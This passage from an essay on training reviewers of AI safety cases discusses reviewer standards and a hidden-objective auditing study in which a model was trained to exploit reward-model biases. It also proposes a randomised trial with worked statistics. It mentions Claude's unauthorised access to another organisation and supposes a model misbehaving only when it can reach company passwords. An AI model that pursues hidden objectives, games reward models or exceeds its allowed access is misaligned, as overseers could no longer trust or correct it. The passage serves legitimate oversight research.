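Published reviews can teach trainees some of the standards that an apprentice would learn from a master. For example, trainees could review an Anthropic risk report, then compare their ratings and reasons with METR's. The new rules in California and New York could produce more of this material. Organisations that California designates will have to send the state an annual summary of their methods, and New York's reviewers would have to publish a summary of each report within 60 days of finishing it. Both kinds of summary can leave out sensitive information, so trainees may not see the evidence behind the hardest judgments.

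But a group that learns this way may agree confidently on the wrong standard. Newcomers might copy METR's practice of calling an issue critical only if they disagree with the developer's conclusion, and later reviewers might cite those newcomers. The practice would then seem to have wide support, although most reviewers would have adopted it without testing it.

Adding reviewers does little to correct a shared mistake. If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five apply the same standard and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. They will also always agree, which could make their verdict more convincing than it should be.

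An organiser could reduce this danger by having separate groups reach verdicts before they talk to each other, and by including people from other industries. If the groups' verdicts differed, the organiser would know that the standard was in dispute, though not which group was right.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. These evaluators could learn a great deal from the companies' staff, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who directs a consultancy, told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture". Evaluators who learned inside only one company might adopt its idea of acceptable risk, so trainees should work with more than one developer if they can.

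### A model with a planted objective

Known-answer exercises can correct a whole group, including its teachers. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to look for worrying behaviour and its cause.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases for them, such as giving recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained the language model on documents describing these biases, and then trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited some of the biases they had left out of the second stage, which suggested it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from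 reward models.

Three of the four teams discovered the objective. They had access to the model's internals and training data, and their methods included searching the data and analysing patterns inside the model. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers. Access may explain the difference, but if exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance it would be this one.

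The exercise shows that organisers can create a difficult problem whose answer they know. It provides less evidence about real reviews because, as METR argues, reviewers who find such a broad fault might still miss a subtle one. This objective affected the model's behaviour on many ordinary tasks, so a team could come across signs of it almost anywhere. A model that misbehaved only when it could reach a particular company's passwords might look normal in thousands of conversations.

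Organisers could make the exercise harder by planting narrower faults, and could check for false alarms by including models with no planted fault. Trainees could also practise on a real fault if Anthropic shared some of the transcripts in which its first search overlooked Claude's unauthorised access to another organisation.

Marks and colleagues tested people on investigating a model, not on reviewing a written argument. A course for safety reviewers could combine the two by giving trainees access to a model, the developer's test results, and a safety case claiming that the model has no hidden objective. Trainees would have to decide whether the tests support the claim before choosing what to investigate themselves.

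### A trial of reviewer training

A randomised trial could show whether such a course works. Researchers could write four short safety cases for AI systems and make two versions of each, one with five inserted flaws and one without. Every participant would review two flawed versions and two clean ones, each from a different case, without knowing which were which. The clean versions might have flaws of their own, but the researchers would know exactly how the two versions differed.

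The inserted flaws should include an unsupported claim, results from an earlier version of the model, a factual error that an appendix exposes, and an omitted hazard. The course should cover only some of these types. A few should be subtle enough to meet METR's objection, perhaps affecting one sentence in a long report.

The participants could be engineers and AI researchers who had never reviewed a safety case. All would first review one practice case. The researchers would then randomly assign half to a course with exercises and feedback, and give the rest the same reading material without the exercises. Everyone would review the four test cases soon afterwards. They would review a fresh set six months later, because the gap between trained and untrained reviewers at the BMJ had narrowed by then. Both groups should have the same AI models, since real reviewers use them.

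Markers who didn't know which group a review came from would count the flaws found. If an objection didn't match an inserted flaw, a separate panel would decide whether it was a real flaw or a false alarm. To separate skill from harshness, participants could also mark each step of the arguments as sound or flawed. A standard measure of how well someone tells the two apart is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of flawed steps the participant marks as flawed, and F is the share of sound steps the participant marks as flawed. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve.

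Suppose a trainee catches 60% of the flawed steps before the course and objects to 20% of the sound ones, for a d′ of about 1.09. After the course, the trainee catches 80% but also objects to 42% of the sound steps, for a d′ of about 1.04. The trainee now finds more flaws but is no better at distinguishing flawed steps from sound ones. Participants should also state how likely each case is to hold, so that the researchers can measure calibration.

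The size of the trial depends on how much the course helps. Suppose untrained people find three of the ten inserted flaws, roughly the rate at the BMJ, and trained people find four. If scores have a standard deviation of two flaws, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2/1)² ≈ 63

The trial would need 126 people in all, or about 500 if the course helped people find only half a flaw more. The smaller number looks achievable, since 102 people finished the software engineering conference's course for new reviewers. Adjusting for scores on the practice case could reduce the number of people needed.

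The trial could go ahead despite the shortage of experienced reviewers, because the participants would be newcomers. A few veterans would have to help write the cases and judge unexpected objections. Other veterans could take the same test without the course, to show how close trained newcomers come to veteran performance. If the veterans found many flaws that nobody from the course noticed, the search for cues missing from the course could start with those flaws.

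A trial that began in early 2027 could report its first results before 1 January 2028, California's deadline for its criteria. The New York bill would give that state's regulator until July 2028 to write its own. Both states could then test applicants on similar cases, provided the organisers kept some of the cases secret.
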